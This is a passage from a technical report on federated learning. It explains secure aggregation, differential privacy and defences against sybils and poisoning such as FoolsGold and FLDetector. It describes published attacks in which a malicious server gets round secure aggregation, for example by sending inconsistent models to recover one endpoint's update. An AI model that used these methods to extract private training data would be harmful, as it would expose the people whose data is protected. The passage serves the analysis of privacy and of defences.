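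Small masks like these would still leak a little. If the server knew that no mask entry exceeded 10, it could infer from an entry of 25 in A's message that A's update was at least 5 there, because A adds only two masks. Real protocols avoid this by using whole numbers that wrap round like the hours on a clock. With the 16 values from 0 to 15, C's message becomes (12, 9), and the three messages add up to (17, 18), which wraps round to (1, 2). If each mask is uniform over the whole range, every possible message is equally likely whatever the update. Endpoints must first scale and round their updates to whole numbers. Hartmann and Kairouz (2023) report in *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* that 12 bits per parameter, or 4,096 possible values, were enough to preserve accuracy in a production system at Google.

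### The protocol step by step

Sending a separate mask for every pair of clients would be too slow, and one missing message would corrupt the total. The full protocol solves both problems in five steps.

1. Each endpoint creates two pairs of keys and sends the public halves to the server, which passes them on. One pair encrypts messages between endpoints, and the other produces masks.
2. Each endpoint picks a random seed for an extra mask of its own. It splits this seed and its private mask key into shares, one per endpoint, and sends them in encrypted form through the server.
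3. Each endpoint masks its update and sends the result.
4. The server announces whose messages arrived, and the endpoints sign the list. The protocol needs this step only if the server might be malicious.
5. The endpoints send the shares that the server needs to remove the remaining masks, and the server calculates the total.

Two endpoints can use Diffie–Hellman key agreement to agree on a mask without sending it. In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 5 and 23. A picks the secret number 7 and publishes 17, the remainder when $5^7$ is divided by 23. B picks the secret number 3 and publishes 10, the remainder for $5^3$. A then divides $10^7$ by 23, B divides $17^3$ by 23, and both get a remainder of 14. The server has relayed only 17 and 10, and with numbers of realistic size it cannot feasibly work out the shared result. A and B use that result as the seed for a generator, $G$, which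 expands it into a mask as long as the model.

In step 3, endpoint $i$ therefore sends

$$y_i = \Delta_i + G(b_i) + \sum_{j>i} G(s_{ij}) - \sum_{j<i} G(s_{ij}) \pmod R$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is endpoint $i$'s update, $b_i$ is its own seed, $s_{ij}$ is the seed it shares with endpoint $j$, and $R$ is the modulus.

Step 2 uses Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret so that any $t$ shares reveal it and fewer reveal nothing. For $t = 2$, an endpoint can hide the number 12 by drawing a line with height 12 at $x = 0$ and a random slope, say 3. The shares are the line's heights at $x = 1$, 2 and 3, which are 15, 18 and 21. Any two shares determine the line and therefore the secret, but one share alone is consistent with every possible secret. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines, and the real calculation uses modular arithmetic.

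Suppose C loses its connection after step 2. A's and B's messages add up to (5, 9), but their updates add up to (3, 1). The difference, (2, 8), consists of the two masks that C's message would have cancelled. A and B send the server their shares of C's mask key, and the server rebuilds both masks and subtracts them.

This repair is unsafe if an endpoint is only slow. If the server had treated A as dropped out and rebuilt its masks, A's late message of (4, 4) would have revealed its update, (4, 4) − (3, 4) = (1, 0). The extra mask, $G(b_i)$, prevents this. The other endpoints reveal shares of an endpoint's mask key if it dropped out, or shares of its seed $b_i$ if it stayed. An honest endpoint never reveals both for the same participant.

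### Which updates stay hidden, and from whom

If everyone follows the protocol, the server learns who took part and the total of their updates, but nothing else about those updates. An intruder who can only read the server's memory or storage learns no more. The other endpoints learn nothing from the protocol itself, although they still receive the shared model.

A malicious server could tell some endpoints that A had dropped out and others that A had stayed, in the hope of collecting enough shares of both secrets. It would need $t$ endpoints to support each story, and any endpoint colluding with it could support both. With $n$ endpoints, of which $n_C$ collude, the protocol is therefore safe if

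$$2t > n + n_C$$

With 1,000 endpoints and a threshold of 667, up to 333 can collude with the server, and the total still combines the updates of at least 334 others. In a group of ten hospitals, a threshold of seven allows three colluders and leaves at least four other updates mixed together. A higher threshold also means fewer endpoints can drop out before the round fails.

Colluders can always subtract their own updates from the total. If the server's operator secretly ran B and C, it could calculate (1, 2) − (2, 1) − (−2, 1) = (1, 0) and recover A's update, no matter how strong the cryptography was. Sybils can therefore threaten privacy as well as the model.

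A malicious server could also invent endpoints and collect shares through them. Bonawitz and colleagues rule this out by assuming that endpoints register their keys on a public list, where nobody can register for anyone else. Hartmann and Kairouz concede that a fully malicious server might still bypass the guarantees of Google's 2023 system by manipulating the key exchange or adding fake endpoints.

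### Why the totals cannot identify sybils

FoolsGold caught B and C after two rounds because their records were identical. With secure aggregation, the server would have received only the total (1, 2) in each round. It would have received the same totals if A, B and C were all honest, held similar data and each sent (1/3, 2/3) in both rounds.

The masked messages don't distinguish the two cases either. The three messages in the table could have come from this honest group if the masks had been (−2/3, −13/3) for A and B, (13/3, 23/3) for A and C, and (0, 0) for B and C. Bonawitz and colleagues state that, in general, messages with uniform masks look like random vectors with the right sum, so these three messages are equally probable in both cases.

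Any test the server runs on this evidence will therefore flag B and C equally often whether they are sybils or honest. If it flags the sybils 90% of the time, it also flags two honest endpoints 90% of the time. A longer history of identical totals would not help. Server-side rules that keep no records, such as the median and Krum, also fail because they need the individual updates.

Secure aggregation prevents the server from tracing a bad update to the endpoint that sent it, but the server may still detect that something is wrong. If it has clean test data, it might notice that a new model performs badly and reject the round. Bonawitz and colleagues expect to detect obviously malformed totals this way and rerun the protocol with other endpoints, but they add that an endpoint could send something subtler, such as double its real values. *SAFELearning* (2021) likewise notes that hiding local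 models lets an attacker submit any erroneous parameters, and that a server without test data will struggle to notice.

### Where FoolsGold and FLDetector break down

FoolsGold fails at its first step, which is to add up everything an endpoint has sent. If the server adds up B's masked messages from two rounds, it gets B's record plus both rounds' masks, which remain because masks cancel only across endpoints within a round. Without the records, the server can't compute the cosines used in pardoning and the logit function.

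FoolsGold's last step, weighting the updates, fails too. Even if a trusted outsider told the server the correct weights (1 for A and 0 for B and C), the server could not apply them to the total. Applying them to the messages would give (4, 4), which is A's update, still masked. The endpoints could multiply their own updates by the weights before masking them, but the sybils would ignore the instruction. The server could stop selecting B and C in later rounds, since it still knows who takes part.

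Under secure aggregation, the server can still make FLDetector's curvature estimate, which uses only group totals. But the next step needs an endpoint's last update, which the server no longer has.

The server could try to predict the total instead. In the earlier one-parameter example, the honest endpoint's gradient went from 4 to 3 and the malicious one's from −4 to −3, so the total stayed at 0. With a curvature of 2 for each endpoint and a model that moved by −0.5, the total should have fallen by 2. The server would know that something was wrong, but not which endpoint was responsible. But if it had estimated the curvature from earlier poisoned totals, which also stayed at 0 as the model moved, its estimate would be 0. Its prediction would then match the total, and it would detect nothing wrong.

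Reputation systems that score each model by its distance from the centre of the group fail for the same reason as FoolsGold. The part of FLARE that logs how regularly and quickly endpoints respond would still work, but an attacker can easily respond on time.

### The defences need answers, not readable updates

In all the implementations described so far, the server reads the updates to judge them, but the calculations need less information than that. With ten endpoints, FoolsGold can compute every weight from 45 cosines, one per pair. In the three-endpoint example, the cosines after round 2 are 0, 0 and 1, which are enough to remove both sybils. The server would then need only one weighted sum of the updates. FLDetector needs one distance per endpoint in each round.

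Secure aggregation computes only the sum of the updates, but these defences need other functions of them. Letting the server read individual updates is the most efficient way to compute those functions, but not the only way. In 2017, Bonawitz and colleagues judged that even one proof that an update lay within the permitted range would take more resources than their entire protocol, though more efficient proofs now exist.

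The answers can also leak information. A cosine close to 1 between two hospitals' records suggests that the hospitals treat similar patients, even if nobody sees the records.

### How a server can get round secure aggregation

Secure aggregation also protects privacy less than its name suggests, because the total of the updates can itself reveal an endpoint's data. Ngo (2024), in *Secure Aggregation Is Not Private Against Membership Inference Attacks*, found that it offers weak privacy against such attacks even in a single round, because adding other independent updates does little to hide any one update when the updates have many dimensions.

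As a simplified example, suppose 101 updates each have length 1 and point in random directions in 10,000 dimensions. An attacker who suspects that a particular update is in the total can test this by taking the dot product of the two. The suspected update contributes exactly 1 if it is present, while the other 100 together typically contribute about 0.1 in either direction. Real updates are less independent, but large models have far more dimensions.

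A malicious server can extract one endpoint's exact update by sending different models to different endpoints, as Pasquini, Francati and Ateniese (2021) showed in *Eluding Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning via Model Inconsistency*. The server sends the target the real model and everyone else an altered model that produces a gradient of zero on any data. If A were the target in the example, B and C would each send (0, 0) under their masks, and the total would be A's update, (1, 0).

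The server can suppress a gradient by setting the biases in a ReLU network so low that the neurons always output zero, which stops the error signal from reaching earlier layers. The attack works with any number of endpoints, and the server knows whose update it has recovered because it chose the target. It would work even with a perfect aggregation protocol, since the cryptography correctly adds up whatever the endpoints send. The usual security proofs assume that an attacker cannot influence honest participants' inputs, but in federated learning the server supplies the model that endpoints use to compute those inputs.

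Suppressing the whole gradient could be noticed, so Pasquini and colleagues designed a version that is harder to detect. It suppresses the gradient for only a few parameters, perhaps two out of millions, and alters the target's model so that those parameters change only if the target's data has a chosen property. The server can then check, for instance, whether that data includes a certain record.

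Endpoints could guard against inconsistent models by comparing short fingerprints of the models they receive before releasing any shares. This check would not stop a server that sends everyone the same altered model. According to *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), such a server could recover all the underlying data from the totals over enough rounds, though not necessarily tell whose it was. The only robust defence known, according to the paper, is for endpoints to add noise to their own updates.

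Pasquini and colleagues describe an earlier attack by Lam and others that exploits repeated participation, using information about who took part in each round to separate the totals into individual updates. The attack requires the server to keep sending the same model and the endpoints to use the same data every time. Pasquini and colleagues rule it out for large fleets of phones, but a small, stable group of hospitals comes closer to meeting these conditions.

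### Flaws in the protocols themselves

Some protocols may be less secure than claimed. *MicroSecAgg* (Guo, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2024) reduces the overhead of secure aggregation by having endpoints set up their secrets once and reuse them. Each later aggregation takes three exchanges with the server, compared with five in the 2017 protocol.

Reusing a mask is dangerous if endpoints simply add it to their updates. If B had used the same masks in both rounds of the example, it would have sent (1, 5) and then (−3, 5). The difference, (−4, 0), is the change in its update. Zhang, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Attacks and Defenses in Secure Aggregation for Federated Deep Learning*, say that MicroSecAgg has this flaw, and that someone who intercepts two of an endpoint's messages can calculate the difference between its updates.

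However, MicroSecAgg doesn't send the masked value itself. In round $k$, endpoint $i$ with update $x_i$ and constant mask $r_i$ sends

$$H(k)^{x_i + r_i}$$

where $H(k)$ is a public number that changes every round. If the number stayed the same, an attacker could divide one message by another and the mask would disappear. Because it changes, the attacker has to recover the exponent first. This is the discrete logarithm problem, and MicroSecAgg's security rests on the assumption that nobody can solve it for exponents of this size. The server can do so for the total only because the total is small once the masks are gone. Zhang and colleagues assume an attacker with enough computing power to solve the problem but don't show how, so they have not demonstrated a practical break. Their suggested remedy, a fresh mask for each round, is sensible anyway.

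A firmer example is LaPS, a 2018 scheme for adding up encrypted values that its designers later patented. *LaPSuS*, by Ottenhues and Koch, describes two attacks that break the scheme. In the first, the server can begin decrypting information it should not have after receiving just two encrypted values from a client. In the second, it recovers clients' secret keys if it collects enough encrypted values. The security proof was wrong because it replaced an attacker who sees a client's encrypted messages with one who controls the client. Although the second attacker seems stronger, the rules of the proof don't count attacks on a client that the attacker already controls. The error went unnoticed for almost five years, and the flaws in the proof spread to at least four other papers.

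### What newer protocols cost and whom they trust

The 2017 protocol is slow when endpoints drop out. In a test with 1,000 endpoints and vectors of 100,000 entries, each endpoint needed 1.7 seconds of computing. The server needed 4.9 seconds with no dropouts, but almost seven minutes when 30% of endpoints dropped out after sharing their keys, because it had to rebuild the masks between each missing endpoint and every remaining one. The extra traffic was modest: with about a million 16-bit values and 1,024 endpoints, each endpoint sent and received 1.73 times as much data as it would have uploaded without protection.

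In the original protocol, each device's work grows at least linearly with the size of the group. *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* reduced that growth to a power of the logarithm of the group's size. More recent designs also try to let a device send one message and disconnect, instead of taking part in repeated exchanges.

One of these is OPA, which *DisAgg* (2026) describes as a strong baseline. Endpoints send masked updates to the server and shares of their keys to a committee of randomly chosen helpers. The server can then remove the combined mask once enough helpers reply. This requires heavier cryptography, with overhead that grows with the model and the committee. Endpoints must also trust the committee, since a server that controlled enough of its members could remove individual masks.

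Willow, another one-message design, has a committee that checks the aggregation without holding any private information, but the committee's work grows with the number of endpoints. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) reduces that growth to logarithmic. It supports eight million endpoints, with a proof of less than 60 kilobytes that takes under a second to check. It also closes a gap in Willow's security proof.

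Madathil, Lazzaretti and colleagues (2025) object in *TACITA* that Willow and OPA let the server manipulate the aggregation and so fall short of full privacy. In their own protocol, endpoints sign their encrypted updates. This prevents the manipulation and still takes only one message, but it requires a trusted system for registering public keys.

*Aion* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) spreads trust across several aggregators. Each endpoint shares one secret with them at the start and derives a new mask from it each round, which avoids the danger of reusing masks. With 4,096 endpoints and eight aggregators, Aion ran 564 times faster than Flamingo, an earlier multi-round protocol, and cut message traffic by 98%. Aion can also check the size of a masked update, but only because it keeps the mask small compared with the model, and a small mask hides an update less completely than a uniformly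 random one.

Homomorphic encryption is an alternative to masks. The systems that Costa and colleagues criticised gave every endpoint the same secret key. *Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning using Multiparty Homomorphic Encryption* (Hosseini, Chen and Khisti, 2025) splits the key so that no one holds all of it and any $k$ endpoints can decrypt the total together. If ten hospitals set $k$ at six, a round can finish with four of them offline, and the updates stay private even if the server colludes with up to four hospitals. *One-Shot Secure Aggregation* (2025) combines encryption with masks and keeps updates private even if the server colludes with all but two endpoints. No protocol that reveals the total can do better, because a server colluding with all but one endpoint could subtract their updates from the total to get the remaining one.

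These changes make secure aggregation more efficient or safer, but they don't help FoolsGold or FLDetector. The server still gets a total and, apart from Aion's size check, almost no information about any single update.

### Where secure aggregation is in use

Google has the best-documented deployment of secure aggregation. By 2023 it was using secure aggregation for every update and performance measurement in training Smart Text Selection, the Android feature that guesses which words a user wants to select. Phones also added noise to their updates before masking them. No part of the server infrastructure had access to an individual phone's contribution, so the usual state-based defences could not have run there.

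Gascón and Raykova (2026), in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, report that Google has deployed two generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that its complexity has limited wider use because phones must stay online through several exchanges. Google has meanwhile moved some of this work to protected hardware. One reason, according to Google Research's *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, is that users could not inspect how a server aggregated their data.

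The system that Gascón and Raykova announced in May 2026 combines the two approaches. Each phone sends a single encrypted message, and the aggregation runs inside a trusted execution environment, so individual data stays encrypted even if the hardware protection fails. The first planned use they announced is to measure how well Android's SafetyCore service detects unwanted content, which involves collecting statistics rather than training a model.

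Smaller organisations can adopt secure aggregation without writing their own cryptography. *Secure Aggregation*, a page in the documentation of the open-source federated learning framework Flower, describes ready-made versions of the 2017 protocol and a later variant, SecAgg+. A hospital consortium could use one of these, but it would have to give up any defence that compares individual updates on the server.

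## How differential privacy affects detection

Unlike secure aggregation, differential privacy can leave the server with individual updates to compare, but it obscures them with random noise. Adding up many noisy updates in a record makes the underlying pattern clearer. This helps to expose sybils, but it also weakens the privacy protection of honest endpoints.

### The guarantee and how noise provides it

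Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, give the standard definition. A randomised calculation $M$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one person's record and any set of results $E$,

$$P[M(S) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, P[M(S') \in E] + \delta$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0$, changing one person's record can at most double the probability of any result. The parameter $\delta$ is a small allowance for cases that break this limit.

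In federated learning, the "record" that differential privacy protects can be a single training example or all the data on an endpoint. A phone usually belongs to one person, so all its data needs protection. A hospital may mainly want to protect each patient, which takes less noise. But Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*, warn that patients at a specialised hospital resemble one another, so noise that hides each patient may not hide the hospital's overall profile.

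To protect a whole endpoint, the system first clips its update $v$ to a maximum length $C$:

$$\text{clip}(v, C) = v \cdot \min\left(1, \frac{C}{\lVert v\rVert}\right)$$

The update (3, 4) has length 5, so clipping it with $C = 1$ shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The system then adds to each coordinate a random number drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. This noise has to hide differences of up to 2, the largest possible distance between two clipped updates.

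Dong and colleagues describe the resulting protection with a single parameter, $\mu$. Telling the two datasets apart is at least as hard as telling, from one draw, whether a bell curve of standard deviation 1 is centred on 0 or on $\mu$. They regard 0.5 as reasonably private and 1 as borderline. At 3, an attacker can keep both false alarms and misses down to 7%, and at 6 the guarantee promises almost nothing. They also give an exact conversion to the older definition:

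$$\delta = \Phi(\mu/2 - \varepsilon/\mu) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi(-\mu/2 - \varepsilon/\mu)$$

Here $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$. For $\mu = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, $\varepsilon$ is about 4.4.

For one noisy update, $\mu$ is the largest possible difference divided by the noise, or $2/\sigma$. *Shifted Interpolation for Differential Privacy* (2024) explains that, for vectors, $\mu$ depends on the distance between the two possible updates, not on the number of coordinates.

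The loss of privacy grows with every round. *Identification, Amplification and Measurement* (2022) gives the rule for combining two releases with parameters $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, which is $\sqrt{\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2}$. After $T$ rounds with the same noise, the parameter is therefore

$$\mu = \frac{2\sqrt{T}}{\sigma}$$

To keep it at 1 over 100 rounds, each endpoint would need $\sigma = 20$. In a model with 10,000 parameters, the noise vector would then have a length of about 2,000, compared with 1 for the update it hides.

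Dong and colleagues also prove that further processing of a noisy result cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. So if endpoints add noise before sending their updates, FoolsGold's record can reveal no more than the noisy updates it adds up. Someone who steals the record still benefits from all the earlier rounds at once.

### Three places to add the noise

The same guarantee affects detection very differently depending on who adds the noise. The table assumes 1,000 endpoints, updates clipped to length 1 and a parameter of 1 for a single round. The noise figures are standard deviations for each coordinate.

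| Where the noise goes | Noise each endpoint adds | Noise in the average | What the server can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the server, after inspection | None | 0.002 | Exact updates |
| At each endpoint | 2 | 0.063 | Blurred updates |
| Spread over endpoints, beneath secure aggregation | 0.063 | 0.002 | Only the noisy sum |

If the server adds the noise, FoolsGold and FLDetector can work with exact updates. The noise protects people from anyone who sees the finished model or the shared model between rounds, but an interceptor inside the server reads every update before the server adds the noise. Xiang and colleagues accept this risk, arguing that in healthcare and finance the server is a trusted intermediary with legal responsibilities, and that the threat comes from outside auditors and curious endpoints.

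Even a trusted server can't rely on the usual amount of noise to protect the output of a robust rule. If 100 updates are each clipped to length 1, changing one moves a plain average by at most 0.02. Krum selects a single update, so the same change could switch its choice to one pointing the opposite way and move the result by 2, which would take 100 times as much noise to hide. FoolsGold has a similar problem because one endpoint's record can change the weights of others.

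Xiang and colleagues reduce these jumps by having the server blend each endpoint's vector with the previous round's noisy result before it applies the robust rule. If the old result makes up 90% of the blend, an endpoint can change its blended vector by only a tenth as much. They also prove that attackers make privacy more expensive. With $f$ attackers among $n$ endpoints and $d$ parameters, there are training problems on which the squared length of the remaining gradient is at least of the order

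$$\frac{f}{n}\,G^2 + \left(1 + \frac{f}{n}\right)\frac{d\,G^2\log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 (n-f)^2}$$

where $G$ measures how much honest endpoints' gradients differ. The first term is the cost of tolerating attackers and the second is the cost of privacy. With 25 attackers among 100 endpoints, the second term is about 2.2 times as large as it would be with none.

*DP-BREM* (2023) also relies on a trusted server, which adds noise to the combined momentum. A second version runs the calculation under secure multiparty computation, so even a malicious server cannot read the updates. Islamov, Malinovsky and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions*, point out that DP-BREM's theoretical error rate is better than the proven limit allows. They attribute this to its unrealistic assumption that all honest endpoints' momentum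 vectors follow the same distribution.

If each endpoint adds all the noise itself, a server-side interceptor can get only noisy updates, but the defence also has to work from them. The average is also about 32 times noisier than with the other two methods.

Spreading the noise over the endpoints avoids that loss of accuracy. Each endpoint adds only a small share, and the masks of secure aggregation hide its update until the shares have been combined. This arrangement, which Google's Smart Text Selection used, rules out the usual state-based defences. If a malicious server bypassed the masks, the small share of noise would offer little protection, because a single update with noise of 0.063 has a privacy parameter of about 32.

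### How much noise a record can overcome

The following calculation is original to this report. It covers the case where each endpoint adds its own noise, which is the only one of the three arrangements in which an untrusted server can still compare individual updates.

Suppose every true update has length 1 and the true updates of two sybils have a cosine similarity of 0.9. Honest endpoints' true updates are at right angles to one another. Each endpoint takes part in every round, with the same true update each time, and adds fresh noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each of its $d$ coordinates.

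After $T$ rounds, the steady part of each record has grown to length $T$. The noise in each coordinate has grown only to $\sigma\sqrt{T}$, so the expected squared length of the record is $T^2 + T\sigma^2 d$. The noise in one record is independent of the noise in the other, so the expected dot product is still $0.9T^2$. Dividing one by the other gives the expected cosine, to a close approximation:

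$$c = \frac{0.9\,T}{T + \sigma^2 d}$$

Two unrelated records also have a cosine that varies by chance, typically by about $1/\sqrt{d}$. For $d = 10{,}000$, this is 0.01.

| Noise, $\sigma$ | Rounds, $T$ | Expected cosine of the sybils' records | Multiple of chance variation | Privacy parameter, $2\sqrt{T}/\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 0.45 | 45 | 200 |
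| 1 | 1 | 0.00009 | 0.009 | 2 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 20 |
| 1 | 345 | 0.03 | 3 | 37 |

With $\sigma = 0.1$, a similarity that is lost in the noise after one round is unmistakable in the record after 100. But the honest endpoints' privacy parameter is already 20 after the first round, far above the level at which the guarantee becomes almost meaningless.

More noise only delays both detection and the loss of privacy, because the cosine and the privacy parameter both depend on $T$ and $\sigma$ only through the ratio $T/\sigma^2$. For the sybils' similarity to reach three standard deviations above chance, the ratio must be about 345, which gives a privacy parameter of about 37. This is true whether the server reaches that ratio in four rounds with little noise or in tens of thousands with a lot. At a privacy parameter of 1, the similarity would be about 0.002 standard deviations above chance.

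Three standard deviations is also a lenient threshold when there are many endpoints. With 1,000 endpoints, there are 499,500 pairs, and about 670 of them would exceed the threshold by chance.

Comparing fewer parameters helps, provided that they contain the whole of each update.

| Parameters compared, $d$ | Ratio $T/\sigma^2$ needed | Privacy parameter at detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 14 |
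| 784 | 106 | 21 |
| 10,000 | 345 | 37 |
| 11.2 million | 11,166 | 211 |

Even with 100 parameters, FoolsGold can distinguish the sybils only when the honest endpoints have almost no guaranteed privacy left, because detecting sybils is harder than testing a guess about an endpoint's data. FoolsGold compares two noisy records without knowing what direction to look for, so the noise in every coordinate interferes with the comparison. An interceptor testing a guess already has a direction. For example, it might suspect that an endpoint holds photographs of a particular person and calculate the update they would produce. When the sybils just reach the threshold with $d = 10{,}000$, the expected cosine between the honest endpoint's record and a correct guess is 0.18, or 18 standard deviations above chance.

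The result depends on the assumptions. Real updates change as the model learns, so adding them up gives a weaker signal and the sybils would take longer to detect. The formal privacy parameter would still grow at the same rate, although it is a worst-case limit on the leak, which might be smaller in practice. Pairwise comparison is also not the best way to find a large group of sybils, because a method that pooled evidence from the whole group could detect it at a lower privacy parameter.

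The conflict is much milder if the guarantee covers single examples. Suppose a hospital clips each patient's gradient to length 1 and averages the same 100 patients in every round. Changing one patient then moves the update by at most 0.02 instead of 2. If all the patients' gradients agreed, the averaged update would have length 1, and the privacy parameter for one patient at detection would be 0.37. With a more realistic length of 0.1, it would be 3.7. A record of updates can reveal sybils while each patient keeps some protection, but it also reveals what kind of patients the hospital has.

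FLDetector, which compares each update with a prediction, does no better. The prediction contains noise from the previous round, and the new update contains its own noise. With $\sigma = 1$ and 10,000 parameters, the distance between them would be about 141 even if the prediction were otherwise perfect. A prediction error of 2 that did not come from the noise would raise this distance by only 0.014, while random variation in the noise changes it by about 1.

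### What happens to robust rules

Researchers have mostly studied noise with rules that keep no record of each endpoint. Guerraoui, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in SGD*, gave the first theoretical analysis and reached a discouraging result. Many robust rules come with a proof that works only if honest gradients vary little compared with the length of the true gradient. Noise at the endpoints adds to that variation, so the condition becomes

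$$\frac{\sqrt{V + \dfrac{8\,d\,G_{\max}^2 \log(1.25/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2 b^2}}}{\lVert \nabla Q\rVert} \le k$$

Here $V$ is the ordinary variance of honest gradients, $G_{\max}$ is the clipping limit, $b$ is the batch size, $\nabla Q$ is the true gradient, and $k$ depends on the rule and the share of attackers. The noise term grows with the number of parameters $d$, so either the batch size must grow with $\sqrt{d}$ or the tolerable share of attackers must shrink. Guerraoui and colleagues calculate that ResNet-50, an image model with 25.6 million parameters, would need batches of more than 5,000 examples. They apply the result to rules that use past gradients as well as current ones.

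The experiment used a much smaller model, with 69 parameters, that recognises phishing websites. Five of the 11 endpoints were malicious, and the server averaged the group of updates that lay closest together. With batches of 50, training withstood either the privacy noise or the attack alone, but the combination noticeably weakened the defence. With batches of 500, training withstood the two combined. With batches of ten, the noise seriously disrupted training even without an attack.

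Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, showed that the earlier conclusion was too pessimistic. The condition above is enough to guarantee robustness, but a rule can be robust without meeting it. For a curious server, $f$ attackers among $n$ endpoints and $m$ examples per endpoint, they proved that the unavoidable error is of the order

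$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\frac{d}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + \frac{f}{(\varepsilon m)^2} + f\,G^2\right)$$

leaving out logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost of privacy alone and the last is the cost of robustness alone. The middle term is the extra cost of having both. It is smaller than the first whenever the model has more parameters than there are attackers, which is nearly always true. With 10,000 parameters and five attackers, the first term is 2,000 times as large. Noise therefore does most of its damage by making learning harder for everyone, not by hiding attackers.

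This holds only for a suitable rule. With the median, the proven limit on the middle term is $d$ times larger. Allouah and colleagues instead look at every group of $n - f$ endpoints, measure how widely each group's vectors spread in the direction where they vary most, and average the vectors of the group with the smallest spread. With ten attackers among 100 endpoints, there are about 17 trillion groups to check, so the method is impractical at that size.

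The guarantee in their analysis covers single examples, and the privacy terms fall with the square of $m$, so they are 100 times smaller for a hospital with ten times as many patients. The endpoints also send momentum, a running average of gradients, instead of single gradients. The averaging makes the signal clearer, and it does not weaken the guarantee because the gradients already contain noise before they are averaged.

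*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) tested an ordinary rule, which discards the extreme values of each parameter, in a small simulation. Five of 20 endpoints reversed and doubled their updates on an artificial classification task. The rule raised accuracy from 67.7% to 76.7%, but once the endpoints added noise, accuracy fell to 65.1%, lower than with no defence. The rule still helped the model recognise the rarer class. The noise removed most of the rule's benefit even though it was too weak to protect an endpoint. It was only a fifth of the clipping limit over 60 rounds, which by the formula above gives a privacy parameter of 77.

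*Unveiling the Non-Monotonic Effect of Privacy on Generalization under Byzantine Robustness* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) examines how noise affects the gap between a model's error on its training data and its error on new data. When attackers are present, increasing the noise first widens the gap, then narrows it once the noise is strong enough to stop attackers from telling whether a particular example is in the honest data. Attackers who can tell this can make their attack more effective. A narrower gap does not mean a better model, because a model that learned nothing would have no gap.

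Islamov and colleagues proved that training with noise and a robust rule can work without the common assumption that gradients have a fixed maximum length. Their experiments used only MNIST, so there is still little evidence about large models.

### Noise that cancels

Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, reduce the damage with correlated noise. As in secure aggregation, each pair of endpoints adds opposite random vectors, but these vectors are far smaller than the masks used there. The server can therefore still compare the noisy updates and apply a robust aggregation rule. Most of the noise cancels in the average, except for some independent noise that each endpoint also adds.

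Their system, CAFCOR, replaces the search through trillions of groups with a filter. The server finds the direction in which the vectors spread most, reduces the weight of those furthest out and repeats this at most $2f$ times. If the filter removes an attacker, the noise that honest endpoints shared with it no longer cancels, so each attacker adds to the error. In theory, the privacy error is of the order

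$$\frac{(f+1)\,d}{n^2\varepsilon^2}$$

The error would be $d/(n^2\varepsilon^2)$ with a trusted server and $d/(n\varepsilon^2)$ with ordinary endpoint noise. With five attackers among 100 endpoints, CAFCOR's error would be six times that of a trusted server and about a seventeenth of that with ordinary endpoint noise.

In tests with those numbers, CAFCOR reached 83% accuracy on MNIST and 72% on Fashion-MNIST under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, which equalled the accuracy of training with a trusted server and no attackers. With ordinary endpoint noise, accuracy hardly rose above 30%, even without attackers. When the attackers shared their seeds with the server, CAFCOR's MNIST accuracy dropped by eight percentage points.

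The privacy in these tests was weak. On MNIST with five attackers, $\varepsilon$ was 27.8 after only 30 rounds, which means one endpoint's data could make a result more than a trillion times as likely.

Correlated noise also does little to help a state-based defence. The noise cancels only in the average, so each endpoint's own vector needs about as much noise as before. FoolsGold's records would be as noisy as those in the calculation above.

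Google's keyboard models also use correlated noise, but the correlation is across rounds instead of endpoints. The server adds noise to each round's total and cancels part of it in later rounds. The model is the running sum of these totals, so it contains less noise than it would with independent draws. The privacy accounting depends on how often a phone takes part and how far apart those rounds are. In the older keyboard system, each phone could take part at most eight times, which protected its owner but also left a state-based defence with at most eight updates from each phone to compare.

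### Clipping and noise as a defence

Differential privacy can also limit poisoning without the server keeping any record. If the server clips every update to length 1 and averages 1,000 of them, one attacker can contribute at most 0.001 to the result, however much it enlarges its update. Clipping doesn't change an update's direction, so a server that can read the updates can still compare them by cosine similarity.

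The differential privacy guarantee itself limits what an attacker can achieve. If it covers whole endpoints, replacing one honest endpoint with an attacker can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$, ignoring $\delta$. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 for the whole training run and a model would have a 1% chance of acquiring a harmful behaviour without an attack. One attacker can raise that chance to at most 1.6%, and five can raise it to at most 12%. With ten attackers, the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer constrains them.

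The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* describes differential privacy as a strong defence against poisoning because the protection holds whatever the attacker's goal. It also calls the defence weak, because the noise can harm the model and the attacker has to be restricted, for instance to a few endpoints. Someone other than the attacker must also enforce the clipping and add the noise. A trusted server can do this, but if endpoints do it themselves, a malicious one can skip both steps.

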